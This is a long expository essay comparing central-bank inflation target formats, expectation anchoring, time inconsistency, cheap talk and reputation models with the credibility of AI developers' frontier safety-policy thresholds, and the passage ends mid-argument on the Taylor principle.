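# Points, ranges and thresholds: how the format of a published number affects expectations and the credibility of commitments

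## Target formats, safety thresholds, and what it means for expectations to be anchored

Central banks try to keep inflation low and stable, and most now publish the rate they aim for. New Zealand began this practice, called inflation targeting, in 1989. Ehrmann (2021), in *Point Targets, Tolerance Bands, or Target Ranges?*, cites a count in which 35 of the 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had adopted it.

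Central banks state their inflation targets in different ways. Suppose one announces 2%, another 1 to 3%, and a third 2%, plus or minus 1 percentage point. If inflation then comes in at 2.7%, the first bank has missed its target, the second has met it, and the third has missed by an amount it had declared acceptable in advance. All three targets have the same midpoint, but a firm setting next year's prices could reasonably draw different conclusions from them about where inflation is heading. The firm's conclusion matters to the bank because a firm that expects 4% inflation tends to build 4% into its prices and wage offers.

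Developers of advanced AI systems have faced a related drafting problem since 2023. Their safety policies name levels of ability or risk at which they promise to act, and readers have to judge whether they will keep that promise. Economists have studied the inflation version of this problem for decades, so this section introduces their vocabulary first.

### The formats

Grosse-Steffen (2021), in *Anchoring of Inflation Expectations*, sorts the inflation aims of 29 economies, as of April 2020, into four formats. A point target is a single number, as in Norway. A target range is an interval with no number inside it singled out, such as Australia's 2 to 3%. A hybrid target is either a point with a tolerance band, within which the bank accepts misses while still aiming at the point, or a range whose midpoint the bank emphasises. Sweden had the first kind, 2% with a band of 1 to 3%. The loosest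 format is a quantitative definition of price stability, in which the bank describes what it counts as stable prices without naming a target. The standard example is the European Central Bank's formula at the time, "below, but close to, 2%", and Grosse-Steffen notes that nobody can turn it into a specific number without controversy.

The formats differ in whether they supply a reference value, a number on which the bank wants outside expectations to centre. Point and hybrid targets supply one, while a pure range does not, even though readers can compute its midpoint.

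Hybrids are the most common format, making up just over half of the observations in Grosse-Steffen's data. Points with tolerance bands alone account for about 44% of the observations in Ehrmann's sample of 20 economies, and for nearly three quarters of those from emerging markets. Bands and ranges in that sample both have a median width of 2 percentage points.

The boundaries between formats are loose enough that studies classify the same country differently. Ehrmann describes New Zealand as having had a target range throughout, while Grosse-Steffen classifies it as a hybrid from 2012, when its central bank began to stress the midpoint. Switzerland is even harder to classify. The Swiss National Bank's *Questions and answers on monetary policy strategy* define price stability as a rise in consumer prices of less than 2% a year. In *Comments on Swiss monetary policy*, the bank's chairman, Schlegel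 (2026), described it as inflation between 0% and 2% over the medium term. Grosse-Steffen codes the Swiss definition as a range; Ehrmann finds that it fits none of his types and leaves it out of the formal tests. Such coding decisions are one reason to be cautious when studies that compare countries by format disagree.

### What a range can mean

Two central banks can publish the same inflation range and mean different things by it. *Considerations Regarding Inflation Ranges*, a January 2020 staff memo by Chung, Doyle and colleagues for the committee that sets US interest rates, distinguishes three possible meanings.

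An uncertainty range shows the public how far inflation is likely to stray from the target even under good policy. A central bank that aims at 2% has limited control over inflation because its information is imperfect and shocks occur, some of which force a choice between steadier inflation and higher employment. Sweden's central bank explains its band in this way and adds that the band is not a target interval. Anyone can check such a range against the data, and a bank whose inflation stays outside it for years may lose credibility, which here means the degree to which outsiders believe that an institution will do what it has announced.

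An operational range lets the bank aim at different points within it at different times. If inflation has been 1.5% for five years, a bank that cares about the average might want 2.5% for the next five, and could announce in advance that it will accept anything from 2 to 2.5% during the recovery. The bank chooses this deviation, whereas an uncertainty range allows for deviations that the bank expects but does not intend.

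An indifference range describes how the bank sets interest rates. Inside the interval, policy does not react to inflation at all. Chung and colleagues write this as a modified Taylor rule, a standard formula for the interest rate:

R(t) = γ·R(t−1) + (1 − γ)·[R* + 2 + a·gap(t) + b·d(t)]

Here R(t) is the bank's interest rate, R* is the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and gap(t) is the distance of output from its sustainable level. The weight γ makes the rate move gradually, and a and b set how strongly the bank reacts. The term d(t) is inflation minus 2 when inflation is outside the range, and zero when it is inside. With a range of 1 to 3%, the bank therefore does not react to inflation of 2.9%, but it reacts to inflation of 3.1% as a deviation of 1.1 points from 2%. It responds to output in both cases. The bank may still prefer inflation of 2% to 2.9%, but judge that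 small changes in interest rates do the public more harm than good.

Most of the advanced-economy central banks that the memo surveys describe something like an uncertainty range, and none says it has an operational range or an indifference range. Australia and Switzerland are doubtful cases. The Reserve Bank of Australia calls its 2 to 3% range a "thick point" and denies that it is a zone of inaction, though the phrase suggests that the bank responds less to inflation within the range. Swiss inflation had been near or slightly below zero for several years when the memo appeared, so the memo suggests that the Swiss range may have worked as an indifference range in practice. The survey relies mainly on the banks' descriptions of themselves, and according to the memo, it is unclear how ranges affect actual interest-rate decisions.

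The public cannot see a central bank's intentions, and Chung and colleagues regard misinterpretation as a key risk of publishing any range. The bank may intend the range to show candour or flexibility, but people may conclude that it does not care where inflation lies within it. Ehrmann, drawing on work by Apel and Claussen, explains why this interpretation matters even when people fully believe the bank. If inflation is 2.8% and the target is 2%, a forecaster who trusts the bank can predict a return to 2% over the next couple of years. If the target is a range of 1 to 3%, inflation could stay at 2.8% or fall to 1.5% and still meet it, so the forecaster has less guidance.

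### What anchored expectations are

Anchoring is the degree to which expectations stay at the reference value when current outcomes move away from it. (This is different from the psychological bias of the same name, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's estimate towards it.) Economists have no single agreed test for anchoring. Kumar, Coibion and colleagues list five properties one might look for in *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations* (2015), and check each against a survey of firm managers in New Zealand. The first wave, in 2013 and early 2014, covered more than 3,000 firms.

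The most familiar property of anchored expectations is that the average forecast is close to the target. In the third wave of the survey, managers expected inflation to average 3.4% over the next five to ten years, while professional forecasters expected 2.1%. People should also agree with one another. About a fifth of the managers gave the central bank's long-run figure of 2%, but another fifth gave 5%, and another fifth gave between 5 and 10%. Each person should also be confident in their forecast. When managers assigned probabilities to possible inflation rates, the standard deviation of a typical manager's answer was 2 percentage points, so even someone expecting 2% saw a fair chance of 4%. Forecasts should change little from one survey to the next, but managers often revised their one-year forecasts by 5 percentage points or more while actual inflation was stable.

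The last property of anchored expectations is that long-run forecasts do not move with short-run ones. A temporary rise in fuel prices may lift inflation this year, but people should learn almost nothing from it about inflation in a decade. Kumar and colleagues calculate that if one manager's one-year forecast is a point higher than another's, the first manager's long-run forecast should be 0.1 to 0.2 points higher. They found that it was 0.70 points higher.

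Grosse-Steffen adds symmetry to the list. Five forecasters who answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 2.5% have the same 2% average as five who answer 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 2.8%, but in the second group one forecaster expects much higher inflation than the rest and none expects much lower. A central bank that worries about extreme outcomes will care about that asymmetry even if the average is exactly on target.

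Expectations can have some of these properties without the others, as the formal definitions in Kumar and colleagues show. Let π* be the target and ε a small margin, say half a percentage point. Expectations are *ideally* anchored if everybody puts all their probability within ε of π*. They are *strongly* anchored if everybody puts it within ε of the average belief, and *weakly* anchored if each person puts it within ε of his or her own forecast. They are *consistently* anchored if each person's beliefs barely change between surveys, and *increasingly* anchored if the strong condition holds for distant horizons, whether or not it holds for near ones. Only the ideal definition mentions π*, so a population could satisfy the other four even if its beliefs were centred on a number other than the target.

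In a hypothetical example, the target is 2% and actual inflation jumps from 2% to 4%. Five forecasters are surveyed before and after the jump about what inflation will be in five years. Pass-through is the change in expected inflation for each percentage point of change in actual inflation.

| Panel | Forecasts before (%) | Forecasts after (%) | Average before and after (%) | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
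| A | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | the same | 3.0, 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 | the same | 2.0, 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 2.0, 3.0 | 0.5 |

A researcher who measures only pass-through will rate panel A as perfectly anchored, although its members expect inflation a full point above the target. Panel B also scores zero, and its average is on target, but its members disagree widely. Panel C looks best before inflation jumps, but its expectations shift as soon as inflation does. Grosse-Steffen makes the same observation about real data, where forecasts may react less to current inflation under one format and still lie further from the announced aim.

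Expectations can also settle away from the target without a shock. Chung and colleagues simulated an economy in which people learn about long-run inflation only from past inflation, and started it with long-run expectations 0.2 points below a 2% target. When policy did not respond to inflation within a range, neither expectations nor inflation returned to 2%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that people ignore the announced target, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

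That assumption may have been nearly true of New Zealand's managers. Most of them believed that the central bank could control inflation, so distrust does not explain their forecasts. Very few knew that the bank had an inflation target, and even fewer could say what it was. The format of a published number can only affect people who have heard the number, and weak anchoring does not by itself prove weak credibility.

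### Safety policies and if-then commitments

A safety policy sets out how an AI developer will test its models for severe risks and respond to what it finds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies as of December 2025.

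These policies usually center on an if-then commitment. The developer identifies a way a model could cause disaster, such as by helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would pose that danger, and tests its models against it, typically during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put in place the safeguards it has promised, such as tighter security against theft of the model or barriers to misuse. If those safeguards are not ready, the developer must hold back the release or, under some policies, stop developing the model. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

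The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes thresholds in its *Issue Brief* as notions of risk, fixed in advance, that indicate when further action is warranted. They can be set on risk, compute or capability. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers lack the accident records that make such estimates possible for aircraft. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter, and regards capability thresholds as the workable compromise and the most widely used type.

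### A target and a trigger

An inflation target is a value that the central bank wants to reach, and it can miss on either side. With a 2% target, the bank tries to push inflation up when it is at 1% and down when it is at 3%, and even at 2% it has to keep adjusting policy to keep it there. A safety threshold triggers an action that the developer has promised to take when a model crosses it. The developer is not trying to bring its model to the threshold, so a model far below it is not a failure.

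Outsiders therefore form expectations about different things. With an inflation target, they can forecast inflation in five years and compare the forecast with 2%. With a safety threshold, they estimate the probability that the developer will add the safeguards or stop if a model reaches that level. Several of the anchoring criteria still apply, since outsiders can disagree about that probability, hold their view with more or less confidence, or revise it after each new model. Closeness to the target has to be replaced, perhaps by a probability near one that the developer acts as promised. Loose wording in a threshold also leaves open when the developer must act, whereas a range for inflation leaves open where inflation will settle.

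Inflation targeting does include triggers at the edges of some bands. The Bank of England has a point target, but if inflation strays from it by more than 1 percentage point, the committee that sets interest rates must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining how it will bring inflation back. This rule is more like a safety threshold than the target itself is, but writing a letter is a much smaller burden than delaying a product. The inflation figure that triggers the letter is also public and comes from outside the bank. National statisticians generally compile the price index, as the Federal Statistical Office does in Switzerland, whereas AI developers commit in their policies to testing their own models. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold is still an open question.

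## Why a precise promise may not be believed: time inconsistency and cheap talk

Even if everyone agrees on how to measure a threshold or which price index to use, the public may still doubt that the institution will keep its promise. Economists have studied two reasons for this doubt. The institution may later find that it does better by breaking the promise, or it may know its own aims better than the public does and gain by misstating them. Both reasons have been used to argue for publishing a range instead of a number, but one supports that conclusion much more strongly than the other.

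### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when its maker announces it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for dams and levees. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can see that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So people build, and then the government builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it.

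Nobody in these examples is short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future effect of each decision. The problem arises because people act today on what they expect the policymaker to do tomorrow. By tomorrow, their actions are in the past, and the policymaker has no reason to consider how its choice influenced them. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even if all households are identical, so it doesn't require a conflict of interests within society.

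Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. A common version of the model gives the central bank this loss, which it tries to make as small as possible:

L = (π − π*)² + λ(y − k)², where y = π − πᵉ

Here π is inflation, π* is the rate the bank wants, and πᵉ is the rate people expected when they agreed on wages. y is output relative to its normal level, and it rises point for point with unexpected inflation. The bank wants output to be k above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output.

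Take π* = 2, λ = 0.5 and k = 2, and suppose people believe the bank's promise of 2%. The bank now treats πᵉ = 2 as a fact. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π to zero gives its best choice:

π = [π* + λ(πᵉ + k)] / (1 + λ)

This comes to 2.67%. People who understand the bank's incentives can make the same calculation, so they will not expect 2%. If they expect 2.67%, the bank's best choice rises to 2.89%, and if they expect 2.89%, it rises to 2.96%. This continues until the bank no longer gains by exceeding expectations. Setting πᵉ equal to π in the formula gives π = π* + λk, which is 3%. Since nobody is surprised, output stays at its normal level despite the extra point of inflation.

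| Case | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the bank keeps it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 2 | 2.67 | +0.67 | 1.33 |
| People expect a broken promise and the bank breaks it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| People expect a broken promise but the bank keeps it | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4.5 |

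The last row shows why a distrusted bank cannot solve the problem by keeping its promise once. Firms have agreed to wages that suit 3% inflation, so they cut back when inflation is 2%, and the loss is the largest in the table.

The bias comes entirely from λk. A central bank with no wish to push output above normal has k = 0, and could announce 2% without difficulty. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) suggest two reasons a bank might want surprise inflation. Income taxes and unemployment benefits may keep work and production below the level that is best for society. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. With US public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, they calculated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it raised in a year from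 creating money.

### When reputation is enough

A central bank faces the same choice again and again, so breaking a promise now can cost it something later. Barro and Gordon compare the one-off gain from breaking the promise with the later cost of lost trust. Call the gain G. Let V be the value to the bank, in each later period, of having the public believe it, and let δ be the weight it puts on next period's losses relative to this period's. If the public never trusts the bank again after one breach, the bank loses δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on. It therefore keeps its promise if

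G ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] · V

In the example, G is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67 and V is 3 − 2 = 1, so the bank keeps its promise as long as δ is at least 0.4. Barro and Gordon assumed a milder punishment, in which people expect the higher inflation rate for one period and then trust the bank again. The bank loses only δV in that case, so δ has to be at least 0.67.

A less ambitious promise is easier to keep. If the bank promises 2.5% instead of 2%, the promised rate is halfway to the rate that people would otherwise expect. The gain from breaking the promise drops to 0.17, while the value of trust drops only to 0.75. A δ of 0.22 is now enough to make the promise credible, even with one period of punishment.

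In Barro and Gordon's own model, the ideal inflation rate is zero and the benefit from surprise inflation is proportional to the size of the surprise. A single period of punishment is then never enough to make a promise of zero credible. The lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is the rate it would choose without any promise, multiplied by (1 − δ)/(1 + δ). If that rate is 9%, people will believe a promise of 1% when δ is 0.8, but nothing below 3% when δ is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expected higher inflation in wartime because a war makes surprise inflation more valuable and the government less patient.

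The theory does not determine how long the public will distrust a central bank that has broken its promise, yet the length of that distrust affects which promises are credible. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to settle this. They also consider a public that sees inflation but cannot tell how much of it the bank intended. People might then stop trusting the bank whenever inflation passes some critical value, and would sometimes punish an honest bank for bad luck. The edge of a tolerance band could be that critical value.

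Laboratory evidence on reputation is mixed. In *Central Bank Reputation, Cheap Talk and Transparency as Substitutes for Commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2018) paid students to play the central bank and the private sector in a repeated version of the Barro-Gordon game. Inflation was higher and welfare lower when the central banker could choose freely in each period than when they had to commit in advance. An earlier experiment by Arifovic and Sargent was more encouraging. In three quarters of its sessions, policymakers eventually learned to achieve the best outcome, though several later reverted. Those policymakers did not see the private forecasts before they acted, so they could not create surprises on purpose. Duffy and Heinemann think this may explain the difference. Real central banks do see surveys of expectations, so Duffy and Heinemann's experiment is the closer match in that respect.

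### Conservative bankers, contracts and escape clauses

If reputation is too weak, a government can change who makes the decision or what that person stands to lose. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a conservative central banker, one who cares more about inflation, relative to output, than society does. If the appointee's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the formula gives inflation of 2.2% instead of 3%. But such a banker also does less to protect output when a shock hits the economy.

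Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a performance contract can avoid this drawback. Suppose the central banker faces a penalty proportional to inflation, in salary or something else of value. A penalty of 2λk per point of inflation, which is 2 units of loss in the example, exactly cancels the temptation. Because the penalty is the same for every point, the banker's response to shocks does not change.

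Susanne Lohmann (1992) added an escape clause. The government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to overrule that person, and suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times the loss is large enough that the government leaves the banker alone. In a severe shock the government would accept the loss, and the banker, who knows this, gives way enough to prevent the override.

All three remedies need someone outside the central bank to appoint, pay or overrule its head, and people have to trust that outsider to leave the arrangement in place. An AI developer that writes its own safety policy has no such outsider unless a law or contract provides one.

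### Cheap talk

The argument so far assumes everyone knows that the central bank would like 2% inflation and extra output. The second reason for doubt arises when the speaker knows something that the listener does not. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and binds nobody, so it informs only as far as the speaker's and listener's interests coincide. When they coincide fully, it works well. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) gives the example of classified advertisements. Nothing stops a person with comic books to sell from advertising a piano, but the advertisement would only attract the wrong buyers.

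Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a speaker's and a listener's interests partly coincide, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.

Suppose the speaker knows a number t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to take an action equal to t, while the speaker wants the listener to choose t + 0.1. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action they wanted.

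Exact reports are not credible here. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who knew t was 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add more to compensate, and soon the reports would mean nothing.

Now let the speaker say only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at 0.3. A listener who hears "low" guesses the middle of the interval from 0 to 0.3 and acts on 0.15. After "high", the listener acts on 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, and is indifferent between the two words. A speaker at 0.2 wants 0.3 and does better by saying "low", while a speaker at 0.4 wants 0.5 and does better by saying "high". A speaker below the cut would still like to exaggerate slightly, but saying "high" would raise the listener's action so much that the speaker prefers to tell the truth.

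When the bias is 0.1, a third word can't add information. The speaker must be indifferent between neighbouring words at each cut, so each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Two intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the line, which has length 1, but three would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. A smaller bias leaves room for more intervals, while at a bias of 0.25 or above nothing the speaker says is informative. With a bias of 0.1, two words reduce the listener's average squared error by 63% compared with no message.

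### Stein's argument for vague announcements

Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, applied this theory to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He concluded that the Fed cannot credibly reveal its precise aims, because it would like to manipulate expectations, but that it can credibly give ranges that contain them.

In *Can the government talk cheap?* (1994), Conlon describes a Fed with a private exchange-rate target, T, and a publicly known interest-rate target. Next period's money supply affects both rates, so the Fed plans to compromise and set it at T/2. Today's exchange rate depends on the money supply people expect, and it would hit the Fed's target if they expected T. The Fed would therefore like people to believe that its exchange-rate target is 2T, so that they expect a money supply of T.

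The Fed's wish to exaggerate grows with T, so the credible ranges widen the further T is from zero. If T can lie anywhere between −35 and 35, for example, the ranges on the positive side could run from 0 to 1, 1 to 6 and 6 to 35. A Fed whose target is 6 wants people to believe 12, but to lie it "has to tell big lies, rather than small ones", as Stein puts it. If it announces 1 to 6, people will guess 3.5, and if it announces 6 to 35, they will guess 20.5. Both guesses are 8.5 away from 12, so the Fed gains nothing by choosing the wrong range.

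Conlon objects that nothing stops the Fed from inventing a new range. Haubrich shows how this could happen with a bank regulator that privately prefers some level of risk between 0 and 1, and banks that want slightly more. If the difference is 1/24, the regulator can credibly call its preference low (below 1/2), medium (1/2 to 5/6) or high (above 5/6). After hearing "medium", banks choose a risk level of about 0.71. A regulator that wanted a little less risk could instead announce a range of 5/12 to 5/6, and banks that believed this would choose 0.67. Once banks came to expect this, the regulator would have to lower its range further, and the ranges would become as useless as exact numbers.

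The ranges survive only if an unfamiliar announcement makes people change their beliefs abruptly, and Conlon finds such jumps implausible. In a large audience, listeners' beliefs may also jump by different amounts, and the average response may be smooth enough for the speaker to manipulate. Haubrich, who is sympathetic to the theory, still calls it "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" as a justification for vagueness. Conlon's objection is probably weaker where law or custom limits the speaker to a few fixed grades, because an improvised grade would be conspicuous.

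An inflation range that stays at 1 to 3% for twenty years is also a poor match for the ranges in Stein's model. Those ranges are informative only because the Fed would have announced a different one if its aim had been different, so people can't learn from a permanent range what the bank privately wants this year. Ehrmann nonetheless cites Stein as an early argument for target ranges, and Grosse-Steffen takes the theory to predict that any numerical announcement harms anchoring.

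Statements about the future path of interest rates are a closer match, since a central bank can revise them from meeting to meeting. In 2011 the Fed promised low rates "at least through mid-2013", while at other times it has said only that policy would depend on the data. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 to 2025, which found that the markets reacted more strongly when the Fed's guidance was more precise. This counts against any general rule that markets dismiss precise announcements as empty talk, but it does not refute Stein, since the Fed also had a reputation to lose.

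Central banks may have other reasons to be imprecise. In the model in *Reputation for Confidence* (Gati and Handlan, 2025), the public misjudges how certain the bank is of its own forecasts, and the bank responds by being deliberately imprecise. Internal Fed documents and newspaper texts largely fit the model, although the Fed adjusted less to its reputation than the model implies it should.

### Believing an aim and keeping a promise

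Stein's model supports the claim that imprecision can make a statement about private aims believable. It does not support the separate claim that imprecision can make a promise about future conduct binding, so it does not establish that vague targets are more credible than exact ones in general. The Fed in the model sets the money supply at T/2 whatever it has announced, so the announcement changes what people know but not what the Fed later does.

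The inflation example shows why the second claim does not follow. Suppose the bank promises 1 to 3% instead of 2%. Its incentives are the same, so it still chooses 3%, and people still expect 3%. The bank has technically kept its promise, but expectations are no closer to 2%. If it promised 1.5 to 2.5%, it would break that promise for the same reason it breaks a promise of 2%. A penalty for leaving the range could hold inflation below the upper edge, but then the penalty would be restraining inflation rather than the range, and the edge is itself an exact number.

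A promise can also be looser without being vaguer. The promise of 2.5% was easier to keep than the promise of 2% because there was less to gain from breaking it, but it was just as exact and as easy to check.

In one version of Duffy and Heinemann's experiment, the central banker could announce a policy target but did not have to follow it. Welfare improved somewhat, but the benefit seemed to shrink as players gained experience. No form of communication tested in the experiment came close to the results of real commitment. An AI developer's pledge to halt a dangerous model is also a promise about conduct, so Stein's theory gives no reason to think that vague wording would make it more binding.

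### Promises by an institution of doubtful reputation

The public often does not know whether an institution can keep its promises. *Rules without Commitment* (Dovis and Kirpalani, 2019) studies the rules that such an institution should have. In its model, one party designs a rule, such as an inflation target, the public forms its expectations, and then a policymaker acts. The policymaker is either a committed type, who always follows the rule, or an optimiser, who follows it only when that is in their interest. Nobody else can see which type is in office. The policymaker's reputation is the probability the public assigns to their being the committed type.

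The inflation example can illustrate their main result. Suppose the policymaker's reputation is 50% and the rule is a strict 2%. An optimiser with no reason to care about the future will choose 2.8%, so the public expects 2.4%. The average loss across the two types is 2.4, and the public then knows which type of policymaker it has. Now suppose the rule is 2.5% and the optimiser cares enough about reputation to follow it. Both types deliver 2.5%, as the public expects, and the loss is 2.25. The optimiser also keeps its reputation.

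Dovis and Kirpalani find that, at low reputation, the best rule is the strictest one that an optimiser will still follow, which is looser than the rule that would be best if policymakers could always commit. The looser rule keeps the public uncertain about the policymaker's type. This helps because even a modest chance of commitment improves people's behaviour. At high reputation, a strict rule is better because the public already expects the policymaker to follow it, and the benefit of that expectation outweighs the risk that an optimiser will break the rule and lose the public's trust.

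For a policymaker with a low reputation, Dovis and Kirpalani recommend a lenient and transparent rule. People can easily detect a breach of such a rule, and the prospect of detection gives the optimiser a reason to comply. Opaque rules, under which people may blame a breach on noise, are better only when reputation is high. Grosse-Steffen describes these results as a reason for central banks with low reputations to preserve uncertainty about their inflation targets, but the useful uncertainty in the model is about the policymaker's type. The results therefore do not mean that a distrusted institution should be vague about its aim.

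Dovis and Kirpalani apply this reasoning to the bank bailouts of 2008, which arguably left financial regulators with a low reputation. In their model, the best rule would then have allowed partial bailouts, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the US reform that followed, imposed a very strict policy against bailouts. They reach a related result in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments* (2018), where fiscal rules reduce debt if the central government has a high reputation but lead local governments to borrow even more if its reputation is low.

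Ehrmann cites work on inflation targeting by Carare and Stone, which found that countries with weak institutions adopted less clear and less credible targets. He considers this consistent with Stein's theory, but these countries may also have been avoiding promises they could not keep.

The advice changes when policymakers write their own rules. In that version of Dovis and Kirpalani's model, a sufficiently patient committed type chooses a strict rule at every level of reputation to distinguish itself from the optimiser. AI developers write their own safety policies, so this version fits them better than the version with a separate rule designer.

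### Caps on discretion

A central bank may also know more than the public about the economy, and a fixed number prevents it from using that knowledge. Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2005) asked how much freedom a central bank should have if outsiders cannot check its private information and it is tempted to create surprise inflation. They concluded that the bank should be free to choose any inflation rate up to a cap.

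A simplified example, which ignores the effect on expectations, shows why a cap can help. Suppose the bank privately learns whether the best inflation rate for the year is 1, 2 or 3%, each equally likely, and always wants inflation to be one point above that rate.

| Rule | Inflation when the best rate is 1, 2 or 3% | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| Fixed rate of 2% | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 |
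| Cap of 2.5% | 2, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5 |

The cap lets the bank use its knowledge when low inflation is best, and restrains it when the temptation would take inflation too high. If the bank wanted to exceed the best rate by two percentage points, it would aim for 3, 4 or 5%. Any cap low enough to match the results of a fixed 2% rate would then bind in every case, so no cap would do better than fixing inflation at 2%. Athey and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model, where the best amount of discretion shrinks as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the bank's private information, and can fall to zero.

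Unlike a target range, the cap limits inflation only from above, because the policymaker in this model is tempted only to raise inflation. The cap is an exact number that outsiders can check, and Athey and colleagues assumed that society could enforce it.

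## Models of what a range does to policy and to expectations

A wider promise does not by itself give a central bank better incentives, as the example of the bank promising 1 to 3% showed. A range could still matter in two ways, which work in opposite directions. According to the flexibility hypothesis, a central bank with a range responds less to inflation while inflation stays inside it, and people learn this, so their forecasts drift within the range. According to the credibility-enhancement hypothesis, shocks push inflation out of a range less often than they push it off a single number, so the bank visibly misses its target less often and people keep trusting it. Neither hypothesis depends on Stein's argument that ranges can reveal a bank's private aims. Economists at the Banque de France describe both hypotheses in a blog post and concede that theory does not settle the matter.

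### Why a central bank might respond less inside a range

Economists usually assume that the harm from missing an inflation target grows with the square of the miss, and that the economy responds linearly to policy. The best policy is then to respond to small and large misses in the same proportion, which leaves no role for a range. Orphanides and Wieland (1999), in *Inflation Zone Targeting*, showed that a central bank has strong reasons to depart from this policy if either assumption is changed. Policymakers may see little or no harm in inflation anywhere inside a zone. Alternatively, small booms and slumps may leave inflation almost unchanged, so fine adjustments achieve little.

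Even a bank that sees no harm in inflation inside the zone should not ignore it there, because a shock could push it outside. Suppose the zone is 1 to 3%, and the loss outside is the square of the distance to the nearest edge. The bank forecasts inflation of 2.8%, and a shock will add or subtract 1 point with equal probability. If the bank does nothing, inflation ends up at 3.8% or 1.8%, and the expected loss is half of 0.8², or 0.32. If the bank tightens policy enough to lower that forecast to 2.3%, the expected loss falls to 0.045.

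That is a gain of about 0.28. A bank with the usual squared loss around 2% would gain 0.55 from the same move, so the zone halves the gain from acting. If no shock were coming, inflation would stay at 2.8% and the bank with the zone would have no reason to act. Milani (2025) explains in *Inflation Tolerance Bands and Private Sector Beliefs* that uncertainty about shocks makes some response inside the zone worthwhile in Orphanides and Wieland's model.

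The economy in their model is backward-looking, however. People in it do not consider what the central bank will do next, so a mild response inside the zone cannot change their expectations of future policy.

### Why interest rates must still respond inside the range

Le Bihan, Marx and Matheron (2021), in *Inflation tolerance ranges in the New Keynesian model*, studied an economy in which people do look ahead. The New Keynesian model is the standard tool for analysing monetary policy. Firms in it change their prices only occasionally, so they have to think about future inflation when they do. Leaving out gradual adjustment and the response to output, the central bank's rule is

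i = α·(π − π*), where α = α₀ if last quarter's inflation was inside the range, and α₁ if it was outside

Here i is the interest rate relative to its normal level, π is inflation and π* is the target. With α₀ = 1.1, α₁ = 1.5 and a range of 1 point either side of the target, the bank sets its rate about 1 point above normal if inflation holds steady at 0.9 points above target, and 1.65 points above normal if it holds steady at 1.1 points above target.

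Le Bihan and colleagues prove that a bank that sets α₀ well below 1, or even at zero, cannot rely on a strong response outside the range to keep inflation in check. Spending depends on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If people come to expect one more point of inflation and the bank raises its rate by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. People spend more, firms raise prices, and the expectation comes true. To prevent this, the bank has to raise its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, a requirement known as the Taylor principle.

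A simpler economy, in which prices adjust at once and the real interest rate is constant, shows how the trouble arises. Let d be inflation minus the target. Because the real rate is constant, the nominal rate rises one for one with expected inflation. The bank raises the nominal rate by α points for each point of d, so expected d next quarter must equal α times d today.

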